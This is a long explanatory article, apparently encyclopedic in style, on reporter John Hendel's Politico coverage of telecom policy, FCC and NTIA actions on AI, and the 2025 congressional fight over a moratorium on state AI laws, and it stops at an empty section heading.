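# John Hendel's Politico reporting on AI chips, export controls and US technology policy

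## John Hendel and the technology policy beat in Washington

John Hendel is a Washington reporter who covers telecommunications and technology policy for Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service for people who work on policy. Prowly's *John Hendel*, an entry in a commercial database of journalists, gives his title as "Tech Reporter". He mostly covers who gets federal money to build networks, who may use which radio frequencies, and who sits on the commission that decides. In the 2020s he also began covering artificial intelligence, including rules on AI-generated phone calls, an attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and the export controls that determine which AI chips American companies may sell abroad.

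His Politico articles on telecom go back at least to 2021. The Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, a nonprofit that publishes a digest of communications news every weekday, collects summaries of them on its *John Hendel* page. One of the older pieces says Joe Biden had been president for nearly nine months without making a nomination to the Federal Communications Commission, which dates it to October 2021. Others from around that time cover faulty federal maps of where broadband is missing, the shutdown of 3G phone networks, and the dispute between airlines and wireless carriers over whether 5G signals could interfere with landings.

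### Politico Pro and Morning Tech

Anyone can read Politico's main site, but Politico Pro, which has its own reporting team in the same newsroom, publishes its articles for subscribers. Pro Plus, apparently the cheaper of its two packages, covers 22 policy areas and includes software for tracking bills and regulations, directories of officials, and transcripts. Politico Pro advertises to analysts, researchers, lobbyists and consultants.

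The federal government is also a large customer. In February 2025, after rumors spread online that the foreign aid agency USAID had been funding Politico, Fortune (2025) reported that most of Politico's federal revenue came from government employees buying subscriptions. A senior Politico executive put the total at more than $16 million and said that some subscriptions and licensing deals reach five figures. The Washington Examiner's *Politico Pro and the swamp economy* gave a total of $8 million, of which only about $20,000 came from USAID. Both outlets agree that the government was paying for a product, though the Examiner complained that media, lobbyists, politicians and bureaucrats in Washington live off one another. Some of the officials Hendel covers presumably work in offices that pay to read him. That helps explain why the service devotes so much space to deadlines, vote counts and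 letters between officials, which its readers need for their jobs, but it is not evidence of slanted coverage.

Morning Tech is Politico's technology policy newsletter. Culhane (2024) compiled the February 6, 2024 edition, *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation*, with help from Hendel and two colleagues. Published at 5:45 a.m., it covered the day's hearings, with advance excerpts from witnesses' and lawmakers' remarks, as well as a White House press call from the day before, a court ruling against a data broker, and job changes. The items have no individual bylines, so readers can't tell which ones Hendel wrote. The edition lists a team of 12. In October 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* that Katherine Long would take over as the newsletter's anchor. A month later, Politico hired a deputy technology editor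 to strengthen its Capitol Hill coverage, according to a staff memo that Roush (2025) published in *Politico hires deputy tech editor, names deputy health care editor*.

The February 2024 edition is open to the public only because the office of Senator John Hickenlooper, whose AI proposals it covered, put a copy on the senator's website. Hendel's other freely available work consists mainly of articles on Politico's open site and the Benton Institute's summaries. That sample probably favors features, appointments and big votes over the small daily items that make up much of a Pro reporter's output. The Benton Institute's *Headlines Daily Digest* (2024) warns that the summaries' informal tone may not match that of the original articles.

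### The agencies and the money

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appears in Hendel's work more often than any other agency. Congress created it in 1934 as an independent agency. It regulates interstate and international communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of the Universal Service Fund and Related Broadband Programs* (2023). The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. One empty seat can leave the parties tied at 2–2 and stall anything they disagree about.

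Hendel followed one such vacancy through 2021 and into 2022. Biden eventually nominated Gigi Sohn, a consumer advocate and senior fellow at the Benton Institute. Republicans opposed Sohn, which left the decision to two moderate Democratic senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema. Meanwhile, the commission could not restore net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Sohn withdrew in March 2023. After the 2024 election, Hendel covered Donald Trump's choice of commissioner Brendan Carr as chair, and then Carr's use of the agency in Trump's political fights.

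Another agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), is part of the Commerce Department. It advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, manages the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, and runs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). The 2021 infrastructure law gave BEAD about $42 billion for states to spend on internet connections. Texas got the largest allocation, $3.31 billion, followed by California with $1.86 billion. NTIA must approve each state's plan, and states must meet conditions such as using components that are at least 55 percent American-made in the fiber networks the program funds. NTIA proposed waivers after companies objected that some parts were hard to find in the United States.

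BEAD became a political story because the program had favored fiber-optic cable, while Elon Musk's company SpaceX sells internet service by satellite. Before the election, Hendel wrote about Carr's ties to Musk and the billions that a friendly FCC might send to SpaceX. In 2025 he reported the departure of Evan Feinman, who had run BEAD. In a parting message, Feinman warned against "stranding all or part of rural America with worse internet" to make Musk richer. The rules did change in the direction Feinman feared, though that doesn't establish whether rural households will end up with worse service. KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* describes a program that now allows more satellite service instead of giving priority to fiber, and a House hearing in June 2026 at which Democrats pressed NTIA's head about the change.

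The Commerce Department also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid sending certain products abroad or require a license to do so. These controls cover AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation handle communications law. Their bills seldom pass alone, so members look for larger ones to attach them to. One option is a bill moving through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its contents concern spending or revenue. Another is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense bill to which members often add unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year.

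Hendel's reporting on Chinese telecom equipment shows why the defense bill matters to a telecom reporter. In an article that the Benton Institute summarized, he asked why suspected spy gear was still in American networks four years after the government began trying to remove it. He attributed the delay to a lack of money. Small carriers, mostly rural, had old Chinese equipment that they could not afford to remove and could not repair if it broke, and they told him that federal funding was too slow and too small. English reported in *FCC Commissioner Warns Chinese Tech Is Still 'Phoning Home' To Beijing* that in 2019 Congress ordered the removal of equipment made by China's Huawei but did not fully fund the $4.98 billion job until December 2024. The missing money came through the defense bill, the NDAA.

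### A subsidy runs out

Hendel's early January 2024 article on the Affordable Connectivity Program is a good example of how he works. The program gave low-income households a monthly discount on their internet bills, and its money was due to run out that spring. Hendel asked what would happen to the households and the politicians if Congress let a subsidy for more than 22 million homes lapse in an election year.

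The Benton Institute led its January 3 digest with the article. According to its summary, Hendel reported that Democrats wanted to renew the program, while Republicans worried about giving Biden a success to celebrate during the campaign. Without new money by spring, the government would have to unwind the program quickly. Hendel also recalled that in 2022 Mitch Landrieu, the White House infrastructure adviser, predicted that Congress would find the program "much harder" to abandon once more people had joined. The drawback of that strategy by 2024 was that more households, some of them in swing states, stood to lose the discount.

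Readers learn who wants what, and by when. The summary has much less on whether the subsidy was worth its price, for instance how many of those households would have paid for internet service without it. The Affordable Connectivity Program came out of the 2021 infrastructure law. The summary wrongly dates its start to 2020, when Congress created its pandemic forerunner, the Emergency Broadband Benefit. Hendel covered the move from one program to the other in 2021, when Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's acting chair, told him that cutting the monthly benefit from $50 to $30 would be "challenging".

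A month after the January article, the Morning Tech edition to which Hendel contributed covered the same story. Enrollment had passed 23 million. The White House had held a press call at which Tom Perez, a Biden adviser, said that nearly half of the enrollees were military families. The newsletter described the call as an attempt to build public pressure on Congress. It then listed possible sources of money: a bipartisan bill for $7 billion, revenue from auctions of radio frequencies, or folding the program into an older FCC fund. As evidence it linked to two public FCC documents, one of them on the analysis of the last option that Rosenworcel gave a senator. The links to Politico's earlier coverage lead to subscriber pages. None of the rescue plans worked, and the program expired in 2024.

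The older fund in that last option was the Universal Service Fund, which collects fees from telephone customers and spends between $8 billion and $9 billion a year on phone and internet connections in rural areas, poor neighborhoods, schools and libraries. Hendel had been covering a lawsuit against it, and his articles show how quickly a news report can become outdated. When three judges of the federal appeals court for the 5th Circuit upheld the fund, he reported that the FCC had dodged a disaster, and the Benton Institute's summary adds that the decision "assures" billions of dollars in aid. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, and Hendel wrote that the fund faced the biggest crisis in its existence and that Congress appeared paralyzed. In July 2024, a little over a year after the first decision, the full court ruled 9–7 that the fund's fees were an unconstitutional "misbegotten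 tax". Klein (2024), in *Billions of Dollars for Ed Tech in Schools Are Now in Jeopardy*, counted more than $2 billion a year for schools and libraries among the money at risk.

The Supreme Court upheld the fund in June 2025, on the last day of its term, and Hendel covered the Republican lawmakers who welcomed the ruling. His point about Congress has held up better than the early verdict on the case. Community Networks' *The USF Survives Supreme Court, But Massive Challenges Remain* explains that the fees fall largely on traditional phone services, which people use less and less, while companies that sell only broadband pay nothing. Only Congress or the FCC can change that, and the ruling did not require either to do so.

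### How AI entered the beat

The February 2024 newsletter already gave AI a lot of space. Two House subcommittees were about to hold a hearing on AI in science, a third was looking at AI and free speech, and Hickenlooper had called for AI auditing standards. The longest item covered the National AI Research Resource, which had a funding problem similar to the broadband subsidy's. A pilot project to give academics computing power and data had started under an order from Biden. A White House task force had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress had not provided the money. Supporters had a bill that would redirect funds from the 2021 NDAA, partly because Republicans were reluctant to approve new spending.

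The agencies overlapped too. The edition noted that the Affordable Connectivity Program would stop accepting new households that Thursday. The FCC announced the same day that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices.

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee included both radio frequencies and AI law in its share of the Republican budget package. The text contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and a measure to restore the FCC's power to auction frequencies, which Congress had let lapse in 2023. The auction measure could go in a reconciliation bill because auctions raise revenue. Hendel covered the party-line vote that approved both provisions. Democrats offered other ideas on frequencies and tried to strike the moratorium, but lost each time, according to Prowly's listing of the article. In the Senate, the moratorium's backers tied it to BEAD money, which connected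 the debate over AI law to broadband grants, a subject Hendel had covered for years.

Chip exports are further from telecom. BIS and NTIA are both in the Commerce Department, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee BIS's export controls, and a reporter covering the FCC did not regularly cover either committee. The nearest precedent in Hendel's earlier work is his coverage of Chinese telecom equipment. Washington treated trade with China as a security problem in that case too, but the equipment was already in American networks and the government was paying to remove it.

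## How the FCC and NTIA took up artificial intelligence

Congress has never given the FCC an artificial intelligence law to enforce. In 2024, under its Democratic chair Jessica Rosenworcel, the commission tried to extend its authority over phone calls and broadcasting to cover AI. NTIA, which cannot regulate AI companies, published two long reports with recommendations. Hendel's freely available writing from 2024 covers AI at the agencies mainly in Morning Tech. His later articles follow the FCC under a Republican chair with other priorities.

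### The fake Biden calls

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it, according to WHDH's *FCC votes to outlaw scam robocalls that use AI generated voices*. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he admitted writing the script, hiring an acquaintance to clone the voice, and choosing a caller ID number that belonged to a prominent local political operative who had no part in the scheme. Another company then passed the calls to a carrier, Lingo Telecom.

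The FCC answered with a declaratory ruling, which explains what an existing law already means. The law was the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In 1991 nobody had software that could copy a particular person's speech, and a caller might have argued that a cloned voice producing new sentences was neither artificial nor prerecorded. The commissioners unanimously ruled out that argument. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that they read "artificial" to include AI-generated voices, so the existing restrictions apply to such voices. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) adds that the ruling covers voices cloned from a recording of a real person, and that the law still covers calls on which a live agent selects prerecorded messages.

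The ruling could take effect at once because it interpreted a statute rather than creating a new rule. The commissioners adopted it on February 2 and announced it on February 8. From then on, anyone using an AI voice in a robocall generally needed the recipient's prior consent, and State AG Report's *Don’t Call Me (Auto), Mr. Roboto* notes that telemarketers need it in writing. The FCC can fine violators, and state attorneys general, 26 of whom had asked for this interpretation, can sue them. Recipients of illegal calls can also sue for $500 a call, or up to three times that if the caller broke the law knowingly.

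AI robocalls are subject to the same rules as other robocalls, according to Elias Law Group, which advises political campaigns and has published guidance on running a legal AI calling program. A campaign can use a synthetic voice if it has consent, and an older exemption lets political callers ring home landlines a few times a month without consent. The firm's account is narrower and more accurate than those in news reports, which tended to describe the result as a ban. Swenson (2024), for example, wrote for the Associated Press that the FCC had outlawed robocalls containing AI-generated voices.

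The ruling also covers only phone calls. *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024) mentioned fake footage of Tom Hanks selling dental plans online and a "vile video" of Taylor Swift, neither of which was a phone call. Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* welcomed the decision but called it insufficient to protect elections, "through no fault of the FCC".

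In May 2024 the FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo. Manatt's *FCC Sends Letters to Telecom Companies About AI For Political Calls* reports that the FCC also asked nine telecom companies what they were doing to stop fraudulent AI calls. Lingo settled for $1 million, while the FCC kept Kramer's fine at $6 million. In Communications Daily's *Rosenworcel: TCPA Provided Key Authority Against Voice Cloning of Biden* (2024), the chair credited the 1991 law with making the case possible.

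The fines had more to do with the phone number than the voice. The FCC order on the calls cites a provision against spoofing, or falsifying the caller ID, that Congress added to the same section of law in 2010. Lingo's alleged offense was failing to verify the caller ID information. Kramer could probably have faced much the same penalty if a human impressionist had recorded the message. The commission had imposed fines of $10 million and $5 million over earlier political robocalls without any AI ruling.

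A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025. The acquittal did not cancel the federal fine, but the FCC cannot seize the money itself. If someone refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue.

The robocall ruling appears to remain in force in late 2026, and Brendan Carr, who now chairs the FCC, voted for it. But it has carried less weight in court since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held, in a case about faxed advertisements, that trial judges do not have to accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA. A judge hearing a lawsuit over an AI call can therefore decide independently what "artificial" means, although it would be hard to argue that a computer-generated voice is not artificial.

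Rosenworcel had wanted more consumer protections against AI-generated robocalls. Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* describes a second proposal, from 2024, to add them. The commission had not adopted it when she left in January 2025.

### Labels on political ads

The plan for television and radio was more contentious. Rosenworcel announced it in May 2024, and in July the commission voted 3–2 along party lines to seek comment on it. Stations would have to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would have to disclose that on the air and in its political file, the public record of who buys political airtime. Broadcast executives told Communications Daily that they expected a simple form to be enough for asking advertisers. Pillsbury, a law firm with broadcasting clients, notes that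 the proposal also covered satellite radio companies that originate programming.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) notes that the proposal would not have banned anything. A campaign could still run a deceptive AI-generated ad as long as it disclosed the use of AI. The proposal also depended heavily on advertisers answering honestly and on a workable definition of AI, since editing software uses AI for many harmless tasks. In September, the chair acknowledged that the definition might need work but defended disclosure as the place to start, according to Communications Daily's *Rosenworcel: FCC AI Definition Needs Fine-Tuning, No to 'Department of AI'* (2024).

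The FCC's proposal left out online ads because the agency has no comparable authority over websites, social media or streaming services. A Rosenworcel spokesman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024), that the chair knew the agency's power over AI was limited and wanted to do what it could before the election. The proposal therefore did not cover what S&P Global's *US broadcasters mull impact to political ads from FCC's AI effort* (2024) called the primary means of spreading AI-generated ads, the internet and social media. The same commercial could carry a label on a local station but not on YouTube. According to CyberScoop, Rosenworcel answered that a broadcast rule could be "norm-changing" and lead voters to expect disclosure elsewhere.

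Opponents doubted that the FCC had the authority to act. Sean Cooksey (2024), the Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, wrote to Rosenworcel that parts of the plan fell within the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction. He also asked the FCC to put off any new rule until after November 5, warning that a change weeks before the vote would confuse campaigns and scare stations away from political ads. The free speech group FIRE argued in its *Comments of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rules at any time.

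Carr, then one of the two Republican commissioners, sided with Cooksey. Carr (2024) cited a letter from four Republican senators and a bill called the Ending FCC Meddling In Our Elections Act. SHOOTonline's *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads* quotes Carr as saying the rules would produce a patchwork and encourage "monied, partisan interests to weaponize the law".

The FCC replied that the FEC does not oversee stations and that its authority covers federal candidates but not independent issue campaigns or state and local races, according to TV Technology's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*. The FEC was divided. Its Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, supported Rosenworcel and said no single agency could handle the whole problem.

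This is a better answer to Cooksey than to FIRE, because a gap in the FEC's powers doesn't give the FCC the power to fill it. The FCC had to rely mostly on its general duty to regulate broadcasting in the public interest, and no court ruled on whether that was enough.

Culhane and Hendel (2024) reported in *Cruz escalates FCC review of Soros radio deal*, the August 15 edition of Morning Tech, that House Democrats had written to Rosenworcel in support of the ad rule, while conceding that it might not be finished before the election. The newsletter also covered the alternatives. Senator Amy Klobuchar had just tried and failed to pass two bills on AI in political ads by unanimous consent. The FEC had left a petition from Public Citizen pending for a year, and Weintraub said it would return to the agenda on August 29. This is useful to a lobbyist because it shows in five short paragraphs that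 nobody in Washington was likely to have a rule by November. The newsletter mentions the legal objections only in a parenthesis, "despite GOP objections".

The edition's lead story is easier to attribute to Hendel than the AI item because it has several references to people speaking to "John". It covered a plan for an investment fund tied to the Democratic donor George Soros to become the largest shareholder of Audacy, a bankrupt company with more than 200 radio stations. Senator Ted Cruz's office told Hendel that the FCC commissioners would vote on the deal themselves instead of leaving it to staff. The FCC does not publish proposed orders while commissioners are considering them, so Hendel's readers learned something that was not yet in the official record. The conservative group America First Legal later published the copy of the newsletter sent to an FCC staff member's work address.

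The ad proposal was never adopted. The FEC decided in September 2024 not to write new rules and to apply existing law to AI case by case. Broadcast Law Blog reports that the federal efforts produced no national rule, while a majority of states adopted their own. The state rules differ, so a broadcaster or publisher operating in several states has to check the rules in each.

### Davidson's reports at NTIA

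Alan Davidson, a former Google policy executive, ran NTIA from January 2022 until the end of Biden's term. Hendel's open articles on the agency are mostly about its broadband grants, which involved far more money than its AI work. But in 2024 NTIA published two of the Biden administration's fuller statements on how to govern AI.

The first, the *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024, examined how outsiders could check what AI companies say about their products. It recommended standard disclosures about models, often compared to nutrition labels, along with guidelines for auditors and clearer rules on who is liable when a system causes harm. It urged the government to fund the people and computing needed for independent testing, including the National AI Research Resource, a project for academics that Congress had not fully funded. Its strongest recommendation was that agencies require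 independent evaluations of the riskiest systems. Most of these measures required new funding or legislation that NTIA could not provide.

The second report, in July, covered models with openly available weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and alter it. That helps researchers and small companies that could never afford to train such a system, but it also lets users remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden had asked for advice on whether the government should step in.

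NTIA assessed the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or an ordinary internet search. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to some models. However, with this approach the government may detect a dangerous model only after its weights are public.

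Neither report was binding. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration followed the part of the second report that favored open models, encouraging them and asking NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. Independent evaluation of high-risk systems did not become a general federal requirement. In October 2025, Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Regulators Embrace AI to Modernize Governance and Network Management* (2025) covered a panel of FCC and NTIA officials that focused on how the agencies were using AI in their own operations.

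### The FCC under Carr

Politico published Hendel's "A federal agency goes full Trumpist" in mid-2025, a few months after Carr took over. The summary in Prowly's listing describes Carr as a former "low-key conservative policy player" who was now using the whole agency to fight Trump's battles.

Later events support the second half of that. Carr told senators in December 2025 that the FCC is not an independent agency, according to Michigan Public's *Lone FCC Democrat warns of political pressure on media* (2025). Brookings' *The Trump FCC’s regulatory guile* (2026) says the commission ordered early license reviews for eight ABC-owned stations, officially over diversity policies, and that Disney and ABC sued on First Amendment grounds.

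"Low-key" is more debatable. Carr had campaigned loudly against TikTok and written the section on the FCC for Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration. Hendel's own August 2024 newsletter showed Carr already in a partisan fight over Soros, complaining that Audacy wanted a "new and special shortcut" around the foreign ownership rules. Carr's FCC later waived a different ownership limit for Nexstar, the country's largest owner of television stations. The commission then repealed that limit, according to Brookings.

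Carr made the same reversal on political speech. In 2024 he opposed the AI label as federal meddling in campaign ads, and years earlier he had denied that the FCC had a "roving mandate" to police speech in the public interest. As chair he has used the public interest standard to press broadcasters over comedy and news. He has also pursued talk shows for interviewing candidates, so it is difficult to reconcile his positions by saying that the FCC has more power over its licensees than over the content of an election campaign.

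Hendel returned to the subject on November 7, 2026, days after the midterm elections. The Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted the opening of his article in *Democrats’ Sweep Puts Brendan Carr In The Hot Seat* (SEJ, 2026). He reported that senior Democrats planned to call Carr before several committees over his threats against broadcasters, including one over Jimmy Kimmel's jokes, and that a handful of Republicans had also objected to Carr's conduct. Hendel suggested that the scrutiny might blunt the threats. Three days later, Senator Ben Ray Luján said at a hearing that he expected Carr to testify at least monthly in 2027. *Lawmakers vow aggressive oversight of FCC chair after Democrats take over* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Luján also doubted Carr would still be in office by then. Neither account includes AI among the complaints.

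### AI in wireless networks

When Carr's FCC addresses AI, it mostly treats it as something that networks carry and use. Carr has also raised the possibility of overriding state AI laws, but Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* finds no basis for this in communications law. Hendel's 2025 article "AI is coming for our wireless networks" covered the technical side, which is closer to his old beat than deepfakes are.

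Engineers and fixed software rules have traditionally determined which frequencies a mobile network uses, how it routes traffic and which equipment needs repair. WIA's *Wireless Infrastructure is AI Infrastructure*, notes from an industry event at which an FCC official spoke, describes AI gradually taking over this work. AI would first assist the engineers, and later predict faults, steer traffic around a crowded stadium and reassign frequencies in real time, eventually with little or no human involvement. WIA represents companies that build and own wireless infrastructure, and they hope to sell what it forecasts. WIA also says AI will help network staff and not replace them, which seems hard to reconcile with the goal of networks that repair themselves.

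The other half of the argument is that AI will increase the amount of data on the networks. In July 2026 a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on both halves. Truth on the Market's *The AI Boom Still Runs on Old-Fashioned Airwaves* (2026) previewed the hearing. It argued that investment and network design get most of the attention, though both depend on access to radio frequencies. AI thus becomes another reason to fight over spectrum, which the FCC has clear authority to regulate and Hendel has covered for years.

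## Congress and the fight over state AI laws

The fight over state AI laws became part of Hendel's beat in May 2025, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the proposed moratorium on them together with new spectrum auctions. Prowly lists his report under the headline "E&C Republicans clear sweeping tech plans in party-line vote". Most of the money was to come from the auctions, which Republicans expected to raise $88 billion. Democrats offered four amendments to spend part of it on public programs, such as 911 centers that can receive live video. Each lost 24–29, Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported. The committee then approved the whole communications section 29–24, according to Axios (2025).

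### The House version

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, had released the text only two days before the session began. The moratorium was one subsection of a plan to modernize the Commerce Department's computers with commercial AI. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", including laws already on the books.

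In *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, Hendrix (2025) traces the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" for AI, citing the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used the same phrase and precedent at a hearing the week before the House committee's vote. The precedent is weaker than Cruz made it sound, because the 1998 law began as a three-year pause, not the ten-year moratorium he described, and it stopped certain taxes rather than consumer protection rules.

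The moratorium also had to comply with the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if they don't belong in a budget. Guthrie therefore presented the moratorium as protection for the $500 million that the bill would spend on the Commerce Department's AI systems, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The argument was that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of the products the department wanted to buy. IAPP's Cobun Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to find this reasoning contrived.

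The House passed the package on May 22 by 215–214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later admitted that she had not fully digested the moratorium, as Mueller (2025) reported in *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*. With a one-vote margin, a single Republican who had read the provision and objected could have held up the bill. By June 11, Guthrie was predicting that the Senate would shorten the ten-year moratorium.

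### The arguments for and against

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for a national standard at the committee session. He said that regulating AI was Congress's job, that Congress "needs to get its act together", and that nobody thought AI should go unregulated. The moratorium would hold off conflicting state rules until Congress acted, he said, and "no one wants this to go on for ten years". Guthrie added that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's authority.

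Critics replied that Congress might never act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in California's legislature, pointed out that it had repeatedly failed to regulate the internet, social media and privacy, and predicted a "decade-long regulatory vacuum". A week after the committee's vote, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, blamed the committee's Republican leaders for some of that record, saying in *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan* (2025) that they had killed a comprehensive privacy bill. Guthrie told such critics in Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium*, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing." The House text, however, would have suspended state laws at once and put no federal rules in their place.

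Supporters of state laws said states were already dealing with harms that federal law did not cover. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, listed California laws that had no clear federal equivalent. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, wrote with legislators from six other states that the moratorium would apply even where AI caused measurable harm, such as discriminatory lending. Thierer replied that states could still use their general laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products.

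Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado assistant attorney general, told an IAPP conference that a state might still sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. But Colorado would have lost the power to enforce its privacy law's right to opt out of certain automated decisions. General laws, which cover many harms after they happen, seldom give people that kind of right in advance.

Outside the committee, the dispute crossed party lines. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed one of the broadest state AI laws, supported a moratorium but preferred that it last two to four years.

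### Cruz ties the moratorium to broadband

In June 2025 Cruz dropped the outright ban and instead proposed a condition on federal money. States could get a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI laws, according to a CQ Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. The money would go through BEAD, the broadband grant program. A condition on a grant concerns spending, so it had a better chance under the Byrd rule than a ban. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, which runs BEAD, wrote in Tech Policy Press that this was part of the motive (Weiner, 2025).

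Senators then argued for most of a month over whether the condition covered $500 million or all of BEAD's $42 billion. Cruz's office said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the smaller figure. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the bill held the larger sum "hostage".

A memo against Cruz's text on the Senate Commerce Committee's website explains how the AI condition could reach BEAD money already allocated to states. The bill would let NTIA cancel those commitments, and the condition would apply when NTIA awarded the money again. The text also blocked funds under "this section", which in the BEAD statute means the entire program. Cantwell's reading depended on NTIA choosing to cancel the commitments, so it described a risk more than a certainty. The budget office's opinion doesn't remove that risk, because the office estimates what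 bills cost and has no say over what NTIA does later.

The fight over AI ended up on the telecom beat because judging who was right required knowing how NTIA commits a grant, which states were still waiting for money, and what happens when the agency takes it back. Politico's *Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill health care plans*, a live update from June 26, quotes Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, as saying it would be hard to support the measure without assurances about which funds were at stake. Cantwell told Politico that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, had asked Cruz to rewrite the condition so that it clearly did not apply to the $42 billion. A republished copy of the update has no byline, so there is no basis for crediting it to Hendel.

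Cruz's approach solved the procedural problem but let groups opposed to the moratorium tell rural states that their internet money was in danger. Axios (2025) concluded that the link to broadband had backfired. AI companies disagreed among themselves about whether to risk BEAD funds for preemption, according to Mintz (2025). Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy.

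Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to get the moratorium removed from the bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn worried about how the moratorium would affect a new AI law in Texas. Around the time Trump returned to office, Hendel had written about Republican hostility to big technology companies in "The MAGA culture war comes for Silicon Valley".

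### The failed compromise and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent. She did not want to lose a law Tennessee had passed in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version, which Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) describes. It would shorten the pause from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

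That proviso ended the deal. Almost any rule about AI puts some burden on AI systems, and opponents warned that a company could use the phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the night of June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision, including the $500 million. Cruz said on the floor that "outside interests" had opposed the agreement, which "would have passed easily".

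The Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it, and Cruz voted with the majority. The count is weak evidence that almost nobody in the Senate wanted preemption, though people have cited it as proof ever since. According to a second Axios report (2025), Cruz had already given up and suggested a voice vote, which would have left no tally, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. By then senators had no reason to go on record supporting a moratorium that was sure to fail. The letters from governors and the doubts of Cramer and Cornyn are better evidence of how much trouble the moratorium was in.

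The spectrum provisions in Hendel's May story did become law. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), the Senate bill restored the FCC's auction authority through September 2034 and set up the sale of 800 megahertz of spectrum. Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass the bill, and Trump signed it on July 4.

### The defense bill

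Cruz said in September 2025 that the moratorium was "not at all dead" (Whitford, 2025). Two months later, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, the NDAA, and Trump publicly endorsed the idea.

*For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025), the November 20 edition of Morning Tech, covered the attempt. It lists Hendel as part of the newsletter's team but credits the preemption items to other reporters. A person close to the House Republican leadership told Politico that the difficulty was getting agreement from "all four corners", the top Republican and the top Democrat on each chamber's Armed Services Committee. The leaders of the commerce committees would probably have to agree too. Democrats did not want to override state laws without federal rules to replace them. More than 250 groups, including labor unions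 and school systems, wrote to Congress opposing the plan.

Republicans also discussed combining preemption with rules on children's online safety, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). The plan still failed, and Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, attributed its failure to the split among Republicans.

### The executive order

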